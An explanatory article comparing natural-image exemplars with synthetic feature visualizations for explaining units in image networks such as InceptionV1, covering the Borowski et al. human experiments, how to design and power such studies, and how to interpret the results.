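# Can interpretability methods beat natural-image examples at explaining neural network units?

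## Units, natural exemplars and synthetic images

An image-recognition network uses a long chain of simple numerical operations to turn pixel values into a guess at what a picture shows. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers whose meaning nobody chose, and interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers stand for. One modest approach is to take the network one unit at a time and find out which pictures make that unit respond. Researchers have long done this either by searching a photo collection for the pictures that produce the strongest response or by having a computer generate a new picture for the purpose. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, compared the two with human participants, found the photographs more helpful, and argued that visualization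 methods should improve on this simple baseline. The question since then has been whether any method does.

### Units and activations

Much of the work concerns convolutional neural networks, particularly InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), trained on the labeled photographs of the ImageNet dataset. A layer in such a network consists of channels. Each channel has a small pattern of weights, which the layer slides across the previous layer's output to produce a grid of numbers called the channel's activation map. The numbers are high where the pattern matches and low where it does not. Researchers average the map over its positions to get one number for the whole image.

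Suppose a channel produces this map for a photograph of a dog in a field (real maps are larger):

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The nine values add up to 18, so the average is 2. A carpet photograph that gives 2 at every position has the same average. Averaging discards where in the image the unit responded and how concentrated the response was.

Here, a *unit* is usually a channel averaged over all its positions, and its *activation* for an image is that average. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) use the same definition in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*. Other papers use the terms loosely, so their definitions are worth checking. Some reserve "neuron" for a channel at a single position, some call the channel a "feature map", and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks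 via Feature Visualization*, use "neuron", "cell", "unit" and "feature" interchangeably.

Activations can also be negative when read before the step that sets negative values to zero, as Borowski and colleagues did, and these negative values can be informative. The textbook chapter *Learned Features* shows a unit in the middle of InceptionV1 that responds most positively to wheels and most negatively to something with eyes. The same chapter counts over 5,000 channels in the network's nine main layers, which run from mixed3a (early, mostly textures and simple shapes) to mixed5b (late, mostly objects and their parts).

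### Natural exemplars

To find a unit's natural exemplars, Borowski and colleagues resized and cropped the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set to 224 by 224 pixels, ran them through InceptionV1, and sorted them by the average of the unit's activation map. The photographs with the highest averages are the unit's maximal natural exemplars, and those with the lowest are its minimal ones. One run over the dataset is enough to rank the photographs for every unit, since each pass through the network computes all the activation maps.

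Researchers commonly show the nine top-ranked images for a unit. Borowski and colleagues also showed nine at a time in their main experiment, but they drew them from a pool of roughly a hundred top-ranked images, so different participants saw different photographs for the same unit. The result therefore does not depend on one set that happened to be especially helpful.

The lookup can only find images that are in the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues think the image that would settle what a unit responds to must often be missing, because the space of possible images is vast. They also warn that the top nine images may all show one kind of content when the unit responds to several.

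### Feature visualization

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, began from the same lookup and remarked that there was no need to restrict the search to existing images. One can treat the whole thing as an optimization problem. Write $a(x)$ for the activation of a unit on image $x$, with the weights of the trained network held fixed. They looked for

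$$x^* = \arg\max_{\|x\|=\rho} a(x),$$

that is, the image with the highest activation among all images of a given overall intensity $\rho$. Without some such bound, one could often raise the activation just by turning up the pixel values. The technique goes by the name of activation maximization, and its products are called feature visualizations. In outline:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
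2. Run it through the network and read off the unit's activation.
3. Compute the gradient: for every pixel and color, how much the activation would change if that value rose slightly.
4. Move all the values a small step in the direction that raises the activation, and go back to step 2.

Synthesizing an image uses the same optimization process as training a network, except that it adjusts the image instead of the weights.

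Erhan and colleagues worked with small networks, handwritten digits and tiny patches of natural images. On a large network, maximizing activation alone raises the activation but fills the image with unrecognizable high-frequency patterns. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an image optimized for a network's "bell pepper" output, which the network classifies as a bell pepper but no human would. The immediate reason is that the objective doesn't reward images for looking natural. Natural images are a tiny minority of all possible pixel arrays, and many other arrays activate the unit strongly. These patterns are closely related to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. Why the search produces high frequencies in particular is less clear. In *Feature Visualization*, an article in the online journal Distill, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert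 (2017) suspect that the cause is the operations that shrink a network's maps from layer to layer, which imprint a checkerboard on the gradient, but they admit that they do not fully understand it.

The remedy is a second term in the objective:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x}\,\bigl(a(x) - R(x)\bigr)$$

Here $R(x)$, the regularizer, is a penalty that grows as the image becomes less natural. Each step now follows two gradients at once, up on the activation and down on the penalty:

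$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_1 \frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t} - \epsilon_2 \frac{\partial R(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The two constants $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ set the step sizes, and so also the balance between activating the unit and looking natural.

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert sort the regularizers into three families. The first discourages high frequencies directly, for instance by penalizing differences between neighboring pixels, which removes noise but also some legitimate edges. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that still activate the unit after these changes build up. The third uses a learned model of real images, typically a generator network, and searches only among images the generator can produce. These images are the most photorealistic, but it may be unclear what in them came from the unit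 and what from the generator.

Their own recipe applies random transformations (shifts of up to 16 pixels, rotations of up to 5 degrees, scaling of up to 5%) and adjusts the image's spatial frequencies instead of its raw pixels, rescaling them so that fine detail does not dominate. Each image takes 2,560 steps. To get several different images of one unit, they add a term that favors differences between the images. Borowski and colleagues, and later Zimmermann and colleagues, showed human participants images made with this method.

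### The argument for drawing instead of looking up

Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert argue that optimizing an image, unlike picking examples from the dataset, separates what causes a unit's response from what merely accompanies those causes. Features in photographs are often correlated. If the top images for a unit all show a dog and a tennis ball, as in an example from *Learned Features*, a viewer cannot tell whether the unit responds to the dog, the ball, or the two together. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so more photographs of dogs will not show which of them the unit responds to. When the method was new, Erhan and colleagues had already complained that only part of an input may be responsible for a high activation, and that it is hard to determine which part by inspection.

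A synthetic image starts from noise, with no dog or ball in it. If a ball appears, it is because adding it raised the activation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) later made this point most strongly, arguing that feature visualization establishes a causal link because everything in the resulting image was added to make the neuron fire more.

That argument is good but limited. When the optimization uses a regularizer, parts of the image may be there because they lowered the penalty, not because they raised the activation. Even if every part does raise the activation, the image shows only one way to activate the unit strongly, which need not be the usual way. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert give an example themselves. For one unit in layer mixed4a, plain optimization produced an image with eyes and downward curves, which might suggest that the unit detects the tops of dogs' heads.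 A more varied set of synthetic images included some without eyes and pointed to fur texture instead. Photographs from the dataset supported this, including one of a spoon whose color and texture were close enough to dog fur to activate the unit.

They also acknowledge the advantages of photographs. Dataset examples are already varied, and they show the whole range of activations, from weak to extreme, whereas optimization generally gives a single extreme example. The term added to make synthetic images differ from one another can also introduce unrelated artifacts, such as eyes. They place all the methods on one spectrum, with unregularized optimization at one end and dataset examples at the other. Weak regularization avoids misleading correlations but produces images unlike anything the network meets in use, while strong regularization gives more realistic images but risks those correlations.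 On this view, natural exemplars are the limiting case of a very strict regularizer, and the best point on the spectrum probably doesn't lie in the middle for every purpose.

Zimmermann and colleagues add two doubts. The first is that knowing where a function reaches its maximum tells you rather little about the function elsewhere. The second is that even if the synthetic image does isolate the cause, a person looking at it may not understand that cause. The 2017 article offers selected pictures on this point, but no measurements of what viewers learned.

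### Units with several meanings

Both kinds of image are less useful as explanations when a unit has no single meaning. The standard example is unit 55 of layer mixed4e in InceptionV1, which responds to cat faces, fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues call such units *polysemantic* and maintain that these cases share no subtle underlying feature. A common explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has units by spreading each feature over several units.

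If that is right, the unit is the wrong thing to explain, and one should look for better directions in the layer's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a tool for finding them. It is a small auxiliary model that takes the layer's activations $v$, re-expresses them as a list of new activations $\phi(v)$, often a much longer list, and then tries to rebuild the original from that list. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) gives the simplest version of the training loss:

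$$\|v - \hat{v}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|\phi(v)\|_1$$

The first part penalizes errors in the reconstruction $\hat{v}$. The second penalizes using many entries at once, so a few active directions from a large dictionary describe each image. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* describes a neuron in CLIP, a network that relates images to text, that fires for things as different as cellphones and rulers. It contrasts this neuron with an autoencoder entry that responds to parrots. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied the technique to the early layers of InceptionV1 and found curve detectors that were not visible in the single units. Each such direction has an activation for every image, so one can look up exemplars or optimize an image for it, just as for a unit.

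### A way to compare them, and the price

It is hard to tell whether an image explains a unit by asking people if they feel they understand it, so Borowski and colleagues used a *two-alternative forced choice*, a standard task in psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. A participant sees reference images for a unit, either natural exemplars or synthetic images, and two new photographs, the query images. One query image activates the unit strongly and the other does not, and the participant must pick the one that does. Random guessing is right half the time. Participants don't have to name what the unit detects or know what a neural network is. The experimenters told laypeople that the reference images were the "favorite images" of a computer program and asked which of the new ones would also be a favorite.

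Synthetic reference images take far more computation than natural ones. At 2,560 steps each, nine synthetic images for one channel require 23,040 forward passes through the network and as many backward passes. For all of InceptionV1's 5,000 or so channels, that comes to more than 115 million passes in each direction, whereas ranking the entire validation set for every channel at once takes 50,000 forward passes. Both are feasible on modern hardware, and a researcher without access to a suitable dataset may have to use synthetic images. But when photographs are available, the extra computation is hard to justify unless the synthetic images help a person predict something about a unit that nine photographs would not.

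## Stating in advance what would count as an improvement

Researchers who report that an explanation helps people have often compared it only with no explanation. That test is easy to pass, because viewers can learn something about a unit from almost any picture connected with it. In the main experiment by Borowski and colleagues, synthetic images raised accuracy from near guessing to 82%, but natural exemplars raised it to 92%. Researchers who want to claim that a method beats exemplars should compare it with exemplars directly, and should decide before collecting data which results would support the claim and which would refute it.

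### Measuring understanding by prediction

The task in that experiment is a form of forward simulation, as Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) call it in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. A person receives an explanation and an input and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. Here the output is the unit's activation.

Doshi-Velez and Kim list two other tasks. In counterfactual simulation, people also see the output and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different one. In binary forced choice, people see two explanations and pick the one they find better. Unlike the similarly named two-alternative forced choice, this task records a preference and has no right answer.

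Preferences are poor evidence of understanding, though they are easy to collect. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) gathered over 2,100 responses in user tests with text and tables, and found that people's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them in counterfactual simulation. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) found a similar mismatch with images when people were asked to locate and describe features of six vision models. People were most confident when describing DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 had the lowest score of the six when they had to point to where a feature was active.

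The tests in *Evaluating Explainable AI* also kept the explained examples separate from the test items. A study of units needs the same precaution, because a participant who has seen a query photograph among the reference images can answer by recognizing it.

Borowski and colleagues note that forward simulation is only one way to measure how informative an explanation is, and that it cannot show whether the explanation would help with another task, such as comparing two networks. Doshi-Velez and Kim's general rule is that the evaluation should match the claimed contribution. If a method is supposed to help engineers find a network's mistakes, researchers should test it by having engineers look for mistakes.

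### Gain, superiority and added value

Suppose a study measures accuracy under four conditions: without any explanation ($A_0$), with natural exemplars ($A_E$), with the new explanation ($A_N$), and with both together ($A_{E+N}$). Three differences matter:

$$\text{gain} = A_N - A_0$$

$$\text{superiority} = A_N - A_E$$

$$\text{added value} = A_{E+N} - A_E$$

With invented accuracies, they might come out like this:

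| Condition | Accuracy (invented) |
|---|---|
| No explanation | 55% |
| New explanation | 78% |
| Exemplars | 85% |
| Exemplars and new explanation | 88% |

The gain is 23 points, the superiority is −7 and the added value is 3. The method is therefore a poor substitute for exemplars, though perhaps a useful supplement to them. A paper that reported only the gain would make the method look like a success. Added value can also be negative, if the extra material distracts or misleads people.

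Published metrics tend to measure only the gain. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines "explanation utility" as the probability of a correct prediction with the explanation minus the probability without it, which is the first of these differences. The survey criticizes many papers for lacking baselines. However, the baselines it recommends, such as random directions in a layer's activations or individual neurons, are mostly other things to explain, rather than other ways of explaining the same unit. None of them are exemplars.

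*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses a ratio instead:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{\text{accuracy after studying } K \text{ explained examples}}{\text{accuracy without explanations}}$$

The overall score is the area under the curve as $K$ varies. This helpfully reflects how quickly people learn, but it still compares a method only with having no explanation. The framework comes from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which tested methods that highlight the parts of an image behind a network's decision. Across three realistic scenarios with 1,150 participants in total, the usefulness of each method varied widely.

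Within a single study, subtracting one method's published gain from another's gives the superiority, because the no-explanation accuracy $A_0$ cancels. This generally doesn't work across studies, since $A_0$ depends on the task and the network and cannot be assumed to be 50%.

Testing whether a method adds value to natural examples requires a separate condition. In their 2026 experiment, Colin and colleagues showed every participant a synthetic image, nine natural exemplars and heatmaps of where the feature was active, all at once. This suited their purpose of comparing models, but the results cannot show whether the synthetic image contributed anything. Borowski and colleagues mention combining synthetic and natural images as a topic for future work.

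### Making the claim falsifiable

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that the field has relied too heavily on intuition, and that attractive pictures make this worse because they make people feel they understand, whether or not the pictures are accurate. Their main example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a network. They describe an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. The maps also resembled the output of a plain edge detector, which has no access to the network. Many earlier studies had no such baseline, so they could not have revealed the problem.

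Their remedy is to state a hypothesis that a result could contradict, with a baseline and a measurable outcome. They show how to do this by taking a vague claim about neurons and tightening it in stages. The same can be done with a claim about reference images:

- *Very weak:* "The new images reveal what a unit responds to." It is hard to say what result would count against this.
- *Weak:* "People who see the new images will do better than chance." This could fail, but almost any relevant picture would pass.
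- *Better:* "People who see the new images will do better than people who see none." This is the gain.
- *Strong:* "On units drawn at random from this network, people who see nine of the new images will choose the more strongly activating query image more often than people who see nine natural exemplars."

The last version specifies the rival, the task and the population of units, and a tie would count against it. Leavitt and Morcos's strongest version also compares two explanations and specifies which effect must be larger. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) returns to their argument and calls for "clear criteria for success or failure", a stable target for intervention, and predictable effects of the intervention. By that standard, a forced choice between photographs provides a clear criterion but is a weak causal test, because nobody changes anything in the images.

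### What to hold equal

A difference in accuracy supports a method only if the conditions differ in nothing else that matters.

Borowski and colleagues found that people tended to do better with nine reference images than with one, and better when they saw minimal as well as maximal examples, especially with natural images. A fair test of superiority therefore gives both sides the same number of maximal and minimal examples. The total number of images should also match when testing whether synthetic images add value to natural ones. If one group sees nine natural exemplars and the other sees the same nine plus nine synthetic images, the second group may do better simply because it sees more images, so the first group should see eighteen exemplars.

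**Viewing time.** In Borowski and colleagues' main experiment, correct answers took about 3.7 seconds less on average with natural images than with synthetic ones. If time is unlimited, a confusing explanation may score as well as a clear one because people study it for longer. The experimenter should decide beforehand whether to set a time limit or report time as a separate result.

A larger dataset will generally contain images that activate the unit more strongly, so if the new method uses a generator trained on millions of photographs, it is odd to choose the natural exemplars from only a few thousand. On the other hand, natural exemplars may have an unfair advantage when the query images are natural too. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mainly meant to show how units behave on natural inputs. I would accept that for claims about ordinary photographs, but a method meant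 to predict responses to unusual or manipulated images needs to be tested on query images of that kind.

Barez and colleagues complain that papers often report carefully selected examples and omit the failures. Choosing the test units at random avoids this. Borowski and colleagues found no significant difference between units hand-picked for interpretability and randomly chosen ones, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't show that the two are equal. Any tuning of the new method should use units outside the test.

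The rules for excluding participants also belong in the plan. Colin and colleagues kept only those who passed at least four of six practice trials, answered all four attention checks correctly and finished within three standard deviations of the average time. This left 377 of about 440 people. If they had chosen these rules after seeing the scores, the choice could have biased the comparison.

### Headroom

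If exemplars already give 92% accuracy, no method can beat them by more than 8 points, and added value has the same limit. The real limit is probably lower, because people sometimes misclick or lose concentration. The gain could be much larger, up to 50 points if accuracy without an explanation is 50%. An easy task can therefore produce large gains while leaving almost no room to show superiority.

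It can help to report the share of errors that the new method removes:

$$\frac{A_N-A_E}{1-A_E}$$

Going from 92% to 96% is a gain of only 4 points, but it halves the errors. This ratio becomes unstable when people make few errors with exemplars, and it doesn't correct for a test that is too easy. Two explanations may both score 97% because the query images are obvious, even if one would be much better on difficult images. Borowski and colleagues deliberately chose query images with extreme activations to get the best performance people could achieve. To compare methods, it is better to run a pilot with exemplars alone and make the questions hard enough that a better method could score higher.

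### How many people

Suppose, to take invented figures, that exemplars give 80% accuracy and the researcher wants to detect a new method that gives 85%. The test is two-sided at the 5% level, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its power). The usual approximation for the number of independent trials in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

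Here 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power, while the square brackets hold the variances of single right-or-wrong answers. Using unrounded values for the two constants,

$$n = \frac{7.849 \times (0.1275+0.16)}{0.05^2} \approx 902.6$$

But trials from one person are not independent. Some people are more careful than others, so one person's answers resemble each other more than they resemble a stranger's. The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures this as the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people. With $m$ trials per person, the required number of trials grows by a factor called the design effect:

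$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

With 40 trials per person and a small, invented correlation of 0.05, this is $1 + 39 \times 0.05 = 2.95$. The study now needs nearly three times as many trials, about 2,660 per group. That requires 67 people per group, or 134 in total.

When scores are already high, only a small improvement is possible, and detecting it takes a larger sample. Detecting an improvement from 92% to 94% would take about 2,550 independent trials per group, or nearly 190 people per group under the same assumptions. Testing each person under both conditions, with different units in each, would reduce the number of people needed because differences in general carefulness would largely cancel.

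The analysis also has to account for the grouping. For example, *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared people who received a hint with people who did not. Its main analysis treats each participant's average over ten trials as a single observation. It then shuffles the hint and no-hint labels 50,000 times, within blocks of comparable participants, to see how often chance alone would produce the observed difference. Accuracy was 71.64% with the hint and 62.61% without, a difference of 9.03 points with a 95% interval from 4.76 to 13.25. A second analysis, which models all 1,300 individual answers and allows for differences between participants and between query images, also indicates that the hint helped. A study with an interval this wide would have 80% power only for differences of about 6 points or more.

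### How many units

Units differ, but the calculation so far has treated them as interchangeable. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight volunteers matched sets of images in 2,063 trials. The features tested were directions learned by sparse autoencoders. In a statistical model of the answers, the standard deviation between features was 1.566 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.195 between people.

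Suppose a typical person is right 80% of the time on a typical feature. The same person would be right about 95% of the time on a feature one standard deviation easier, and about 46% of the time on one that much harder. On the typical feature, a person one standard deviation better or worse would still be right about 83% or 77% of the time. Eight colleagues and relatives are too few to say much about how people differ in general, and their task was not the one considered here. Even so, accuracy varied so much more between features than between people that it would be reckless to ignore variation between units.

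Using the same units for both methods removes differences in how hard the units are. What remains is that the new method may help on some units and hurt on others. Suppose its advantage over exemplars varies between units with a standard deviation of 15 points (again an invented figure). If the study uses 20 units, the standard error of the average advantage is at least $15/\sqrt{20} \approx 3.4$ points, no matter how many people take part. More participants would tell us ever more exactly what happens on those 20 units and nothing about the thousands left out. To detect an average advantage of 5 points with 80% power, the study needs at least

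$$7.849 \times \left(\frac{15}{5}\right)^2 \approx 71$$

units, and more once the noise in people's answers comes in.

This is why the units must be a random sample, and why the analysis must treat both units and participants as random samples. For the same reason, it is better to test many units a few times each than a few units many times. Colin and colleagues examined this by drawing subsets of the judgments on 80 DINOv2 units and measuring how much the average score varied. The standard deviation was 0.014 with 30 units and 0.006 with 60. With all 80 units but only three trials on a single image for each, it was 0.028. These figures don't show exactly how adding units compares with adding trials, because the designs differ in their total number of trials and any 60 of the 80 units are bound to average close to the full set. The underlying argument is still sound, because repeated trials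 make the estimate for the chosen units more precise, but only additional units make the sample more representative.

### Reading the result

A non-significant difference does not show that two methods are equal, because a small study can miss even a large difference. To claim equality, the researcher must first set a margin, the largest difference that wouldn't matter in practice, and then show that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within it. The table below uses a margin of 3 points, which is a judgment rather than a standard. The researcher must also say beforehand which requirement counts, whether computation, viewing time or a dataset.

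Testing both superiority and added value gives a method two chances to succeed by luck. To account for this, researchers can either name one main comparison in advance or test each at the 2.5% level, which takes about 21% more trials. A result gets the first verdict in the table whose conditions it meets.

| Verdict | What the data must show | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Superior | The interval for superiority lies entirely above 0 | Use the new explanation instead of exemplars |
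| Equal but cheaper | The interval for superiority lies entirely between −3 and +3 points, and the cost named in advance is lower | Use the new explanation where that cost matters |
| Useful only in combination | The interval for added value lies entirely above 0, in a comparison with an equal total number of exemplars | Show the new explanation alongside exemplars |
| No evidence of benefit | None of the above, even if the gain over no explanation is large | Keep using exemplars, and collect more data if the intervals are wide |

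## Testing whether people can pick the image that activates a unit

The case for treating natural images as the explanation to beat rests mainly on two laboratory experiments that Borowski and colleagues ran at the University of Tübingen. They wanted to measure how much synthetic images help people, and included natural images only as a baseline. To their surprise, the natural images helped more.

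### One trial

Each participant sits in a darkened room with their chin on a rest, 60 centimeters from a screen. The left side of the screen shows nine reference images that activate a unit very weakly (here, with negative activations), and the right side shows nine that activate it very strongly. The eighteen reference images are either all synthetic or all photographs, depending on the condition. Two query photographs appear between the two sets, one from the bottom of the unit's ranking and one from near the top. The participant picks the one that belongs with the images on the right.

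Each query image comes with the numbers 1 to 3, from "not confident" to "very confident", so one click records both the choice and how sure the participant is. Participants have no time limit, but the computer measures how long each answer takes. After each answer, a green box marks the correct image. Lay participants in particular said this feedback helped them learn new strategies.

On the project's web page, Borowski and colleagues summarize the task as choosing which of the two middle images looks more similar to those on the right. Participants reported comparing colors, edges, repeated patterns, orientations and small objects. Some also worked by elimination, choosing the other middle image when one clearly resembled the images on the left.

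For one unit in the early layer mixed3a, for example, the photographs on one side clearly had horizontal stripes and those on the other had vertical stripes. The synthetic images for the same unit hardly showed this difference. Eight of ten participants answered correctly with the photographs and seven with the synthetic images, so a difference that looks obvious to an experimenter may change few answers.

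The weakly activating query image came from the 20 lowest-ranked of the 50,000 validation photographs. Because of a bug that the researchers noticed only after both experiments, the strongly activating one came from ranks 91 to 110, slightly below most of the reference photographs. This hardly matters for the result, since rank 110 is still within the top 0.3%.

### The two experiments

Experiment I compared synthetic images, natural exemplars and no reference images. The ten participants all knew about convolutional networks. Each layer of InceptionV1 has four parallel branches, which differ mainly in filter size. The researchers drew one unit at random from every branch of nine layers, for a total of 36. They then added nine units that looked especially interpretable, most of them from the appendix of *Feature Visualization*.

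Every participant judged every unit under all three conditions, with new query images each time, so differences between people and between units largely cancel. Half the participants saw the synthetic images first, and half saw the natural ones first.

Experiment II dropped the condition without reference images and tested whether expertise and presentation matter. Of the 23 participants, 13 had no particular knowledge of neural networks. The researchers varied the number of reference images per side (one or nine) and whether participants saw the minimal images as well as the maximal ones. Each participant completed all four presentation schemes, with a different set of 20 units for each.

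| | Experiment I | Experiment II |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 experts | 10 experts and 13 laypeople |
| Units | 45, from nine layers | 80, from five layers |
| Reference images | Synthetic, natural or none | Synthetic or natural |
| Presentation | Nine minimal and nine maximal | Four schemes |
| Main trials per participant | 135 | 160 |

Both experiments included catch trials, in which one query image was a copy of a reference image, so the answer was obvious. Participants missed 2 of 180 catch trials in Experiment I and 13 of 736 in Experiment II. The researchers took this as a sign of good attention and excluded nobody.

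### How much better the photographs were

In Experiment I, synthetic images clearly helped participants choose the correct image, but natural exemplars helped more. Participants were correct in 92 ± 2% of trials with natural exemplars and 82 ± 4% with synthetic images, where the margins are two standard errors. Each condition had 450 main trials, so participants made roughly 36 errors with natural exemplars and 81 with synthetic images. Without any reference images, accuracy was close to chance. If it was exactly 50%, synthetic images improved accuracy by 32 percentage points, about three quarters of the 42-point improvement from natural exemplars.

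Participants also chose the highest confidence rating much more often with photographs, but the significance test treats each person's answers as independent of one another, so its very small p-value overstates the evidence. Participants were also 3.7 seconds faster on correct answers with photographs, which is more useful evidence because it rules out the possibility that they did better only by studying the photographs for longer.

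Experiment II confirmed the lead of the photographs under all four presentation schemes. Borowski and colleagues give exact figures for the richest and the poorest of them:

| Experiment and presentation | Natural exemplars | Synthetic images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, nine minimal and nine maximal | 92 ± 2% | 82 ± 4% | 10 points |
| II, nine minimal and nine maximal | 91 ± 3% | 72 ± 4% | 19 points |
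| II, one maximal | 73 ± 4% | 64 ± 5% | 9 points |

(The abstract by Borowski and colleagues has 65% for a single synthetic image, where the text of the paper has 64%.)

When viewers saw only a single image, photographs did slightly better than synthetic images, and this is stronger evidence against synthetic images than the small margin suggests. If synthetic images isolate causes in a way that people can use, they should have their best chance of beating photographs when the viewer has only one photograph and can't compare it with others.

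Going from one maximal image to nine of each kind raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs but only 8 with synthetic images. This may be because photographs that activate the same unit vary a great deal in everything the unit ignores, so a viewer can look for what all nine have in common. Synthetic images for a unit often repeat much the same pattern.

When the presentation was the same, participants' accuracy with photographs was almost the same in both experiments, but their accuracy with synthetic images fell from 82% to 72%. The paper doesn't explain this drop. The hand-picked units in Experiment I cannot account for all of it, because even if everyone had been right on all nine, the remaining 36 units would still have averaged 77.5%. Expertise doesn't seem to explain it either, since laypeople did not do noticeably worse than experts. A plausible cause is the choice of units, since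 60 of the 80 units in Experiment II were new and the reported margins reflect only the differences between participants. The direction of the result is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain enough that anyone planning a similar experiment should be wary of treating 82% as the standard score for synthetic images.

### Layers, units and participants

Natural exemplars led in most layers and in all kinds of branches, though not in every case. Accuracy showed no clear trend with depth, though the lowest layer, mixed3a, and the highest, mixed5b, seemed slightly harder than the rest. The researchers had expected synthetic images to work best in the lower layers, where units respond to simple patterns, and were surprised that they didn't. They suspect that the diversity term and using the same settings in every layer made some of the synthetic images worse than necessary.

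Units that everyone got right tended to respond to clear object parts or shapes, such as dogs rather than humans, or round things rather than angular ones. Hard units had very mixed reference images, or features that matched no familiar concept. Sometimes the two sides gave conflicting clues. For a unit in mixed4a that seemed to respond to eyes, the minimal synthetic images also had eyes, so participants could reasonably have matched a query photograph of a frog to either side, but eight of ten answered correctly. The researchers say they were often surprised by how well people did and could not explain how they had done it.

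Which kind of reference image works better can depend on the unit. For one unit in mixed4d, four of ten participants were right with synthetic images and nine of ten with photographs. For one in mixed5b, nine were right with synthetic images and four with photographs, which were very diverse. These are the most extreme cases among 45 units, with ten answers per condition, so chance probably exaggerates both. But if units like the one in mixed5b are at all common, synthetic images could usefully supplement photographs even though they are a poor replacement. Neither experiment measured this, because no participant saw both kinds of reference image together.

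Hand-picking units made less difference than critics of feature visualization had feared. The nine hand-picked units were slightly easier than the random ones, but the difference was not significant when the researchers tested natural exemplars ($p = 0.59$) and synthetic images ($p = 0.18$) separately. It was significant when they pooled the types of reference image ($p = 0.035$). They conclude that any effect is small.

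Contrary to the researchers' expectations, experts did not do significantly better than laypeople ($p = 0.44$). With only ten people in one group and thirteen in the other, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. The same data showed a clear difference between image types ($p < 0.001$), and both groups did better with photographs than with synthetic images. Among the experts, people who had made feature visualizations themselves did not consistently do better than those who had only heard of them, but some of these subgroups consisted of a single person.

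Later studies can therefore recruit from the general public. Zimmermann and colleagues did so, and report replicating the main finding on the crowdsourcing platform Amazon Mechanical Turk with a subset of the original units. Replication outside the laboratory matters because the original experiments had only 33 participants in total, but this replication came from largely the same research group and used the same network.

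People can evidently use the synthetic images fairly well without finding them intuitive. For three of the hand-picked units, participants rated on a slider from −100 to +100 how intuitively the synthetic images explained photographs that activate the same unit. Ratings varied enormously and averaged near neutral. After Experiment II, they had risen significantly for only one of the three units. In conversation, a few participants called the synthetic images exhausting to understand, and four said that their first gut feeling was more reliable than further thought.

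### Did the photographs have an unfair advantage?

The query images were photographs in every condition, so participants who saw natural examples compared photographs with photographs, while those who saw synthetic images had to recognize a feature in a very different style of picture. The experiments may therefore have measured only how easily participants could match similar-looking images, not how well they understood the unit.

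Participants cannot pick the correct query image by its photographic look alone, because both query images have it. A more serious problem is that the exemplars and query images come from the same collection, so things that happen to appear together in the exemplars tend to appear together in the query images too. Suppose the unit whose top images all show a dog and a tennis ball responds only to the ball. A participant who wrongly concludes that it detects dogs will still choose the correct query image, because the photograph with the ball almost certainly has a dog in it too. Exposing the mistake would require an image of a dog without a ball and one of a ball without a dog, but the top-ranked images rarely include such a pair.

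The task therefore can't distinguish people who know what causes a unit's response from people who know only what usually accompanies the cause.

Borowski and colleagues anticipated the objection and give two replies. First, people mostly want natural inputs explained. Second, supporters of feature visualization present its freedom from natural images as a strength, because it supposedly lets the method capture more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. In these experiments, that freedom did not help people predict responses to photographs.

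The second reply is stronger. Shared coincidences could explain why people did so well with exemplars, but they can't explain why people made so many mistakes with synthetic images. A participant who had learned from a synthetic image that the unit responds to tennis balls would have had no trouble with the query images in the example. Accuracy of 82%, or 72%, on such extreme photographs means that the synthetic images often failed as explanations, because participants either didn't see the cause in them or saw it and couldn't recognize it in a photograph.

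The network may also process the two kinds of image differently. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) compared the activations that photographs and synthetic images of the same class produce in InceptionV1. Through the first two thirds of the layers, the two sets of activations were about as dissimilar as those of photographs from unrelated classes. However, the synthetic images were made for the network's final outputs, so the result is only indirect evidence about units in the middle.

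The first reply is less conclusive because the experiments drew their natural inputs from a single dataset, ImageNet. Examples from ImageNet may be a good guide to other ImageNet photographs but a worse one to medical scans, drawings or security camera footage, where different things occur together. *Feature Visualization* similarly says that methods that sort dataset examples into groups may be less helpful for understanding how a model will behave on different data.

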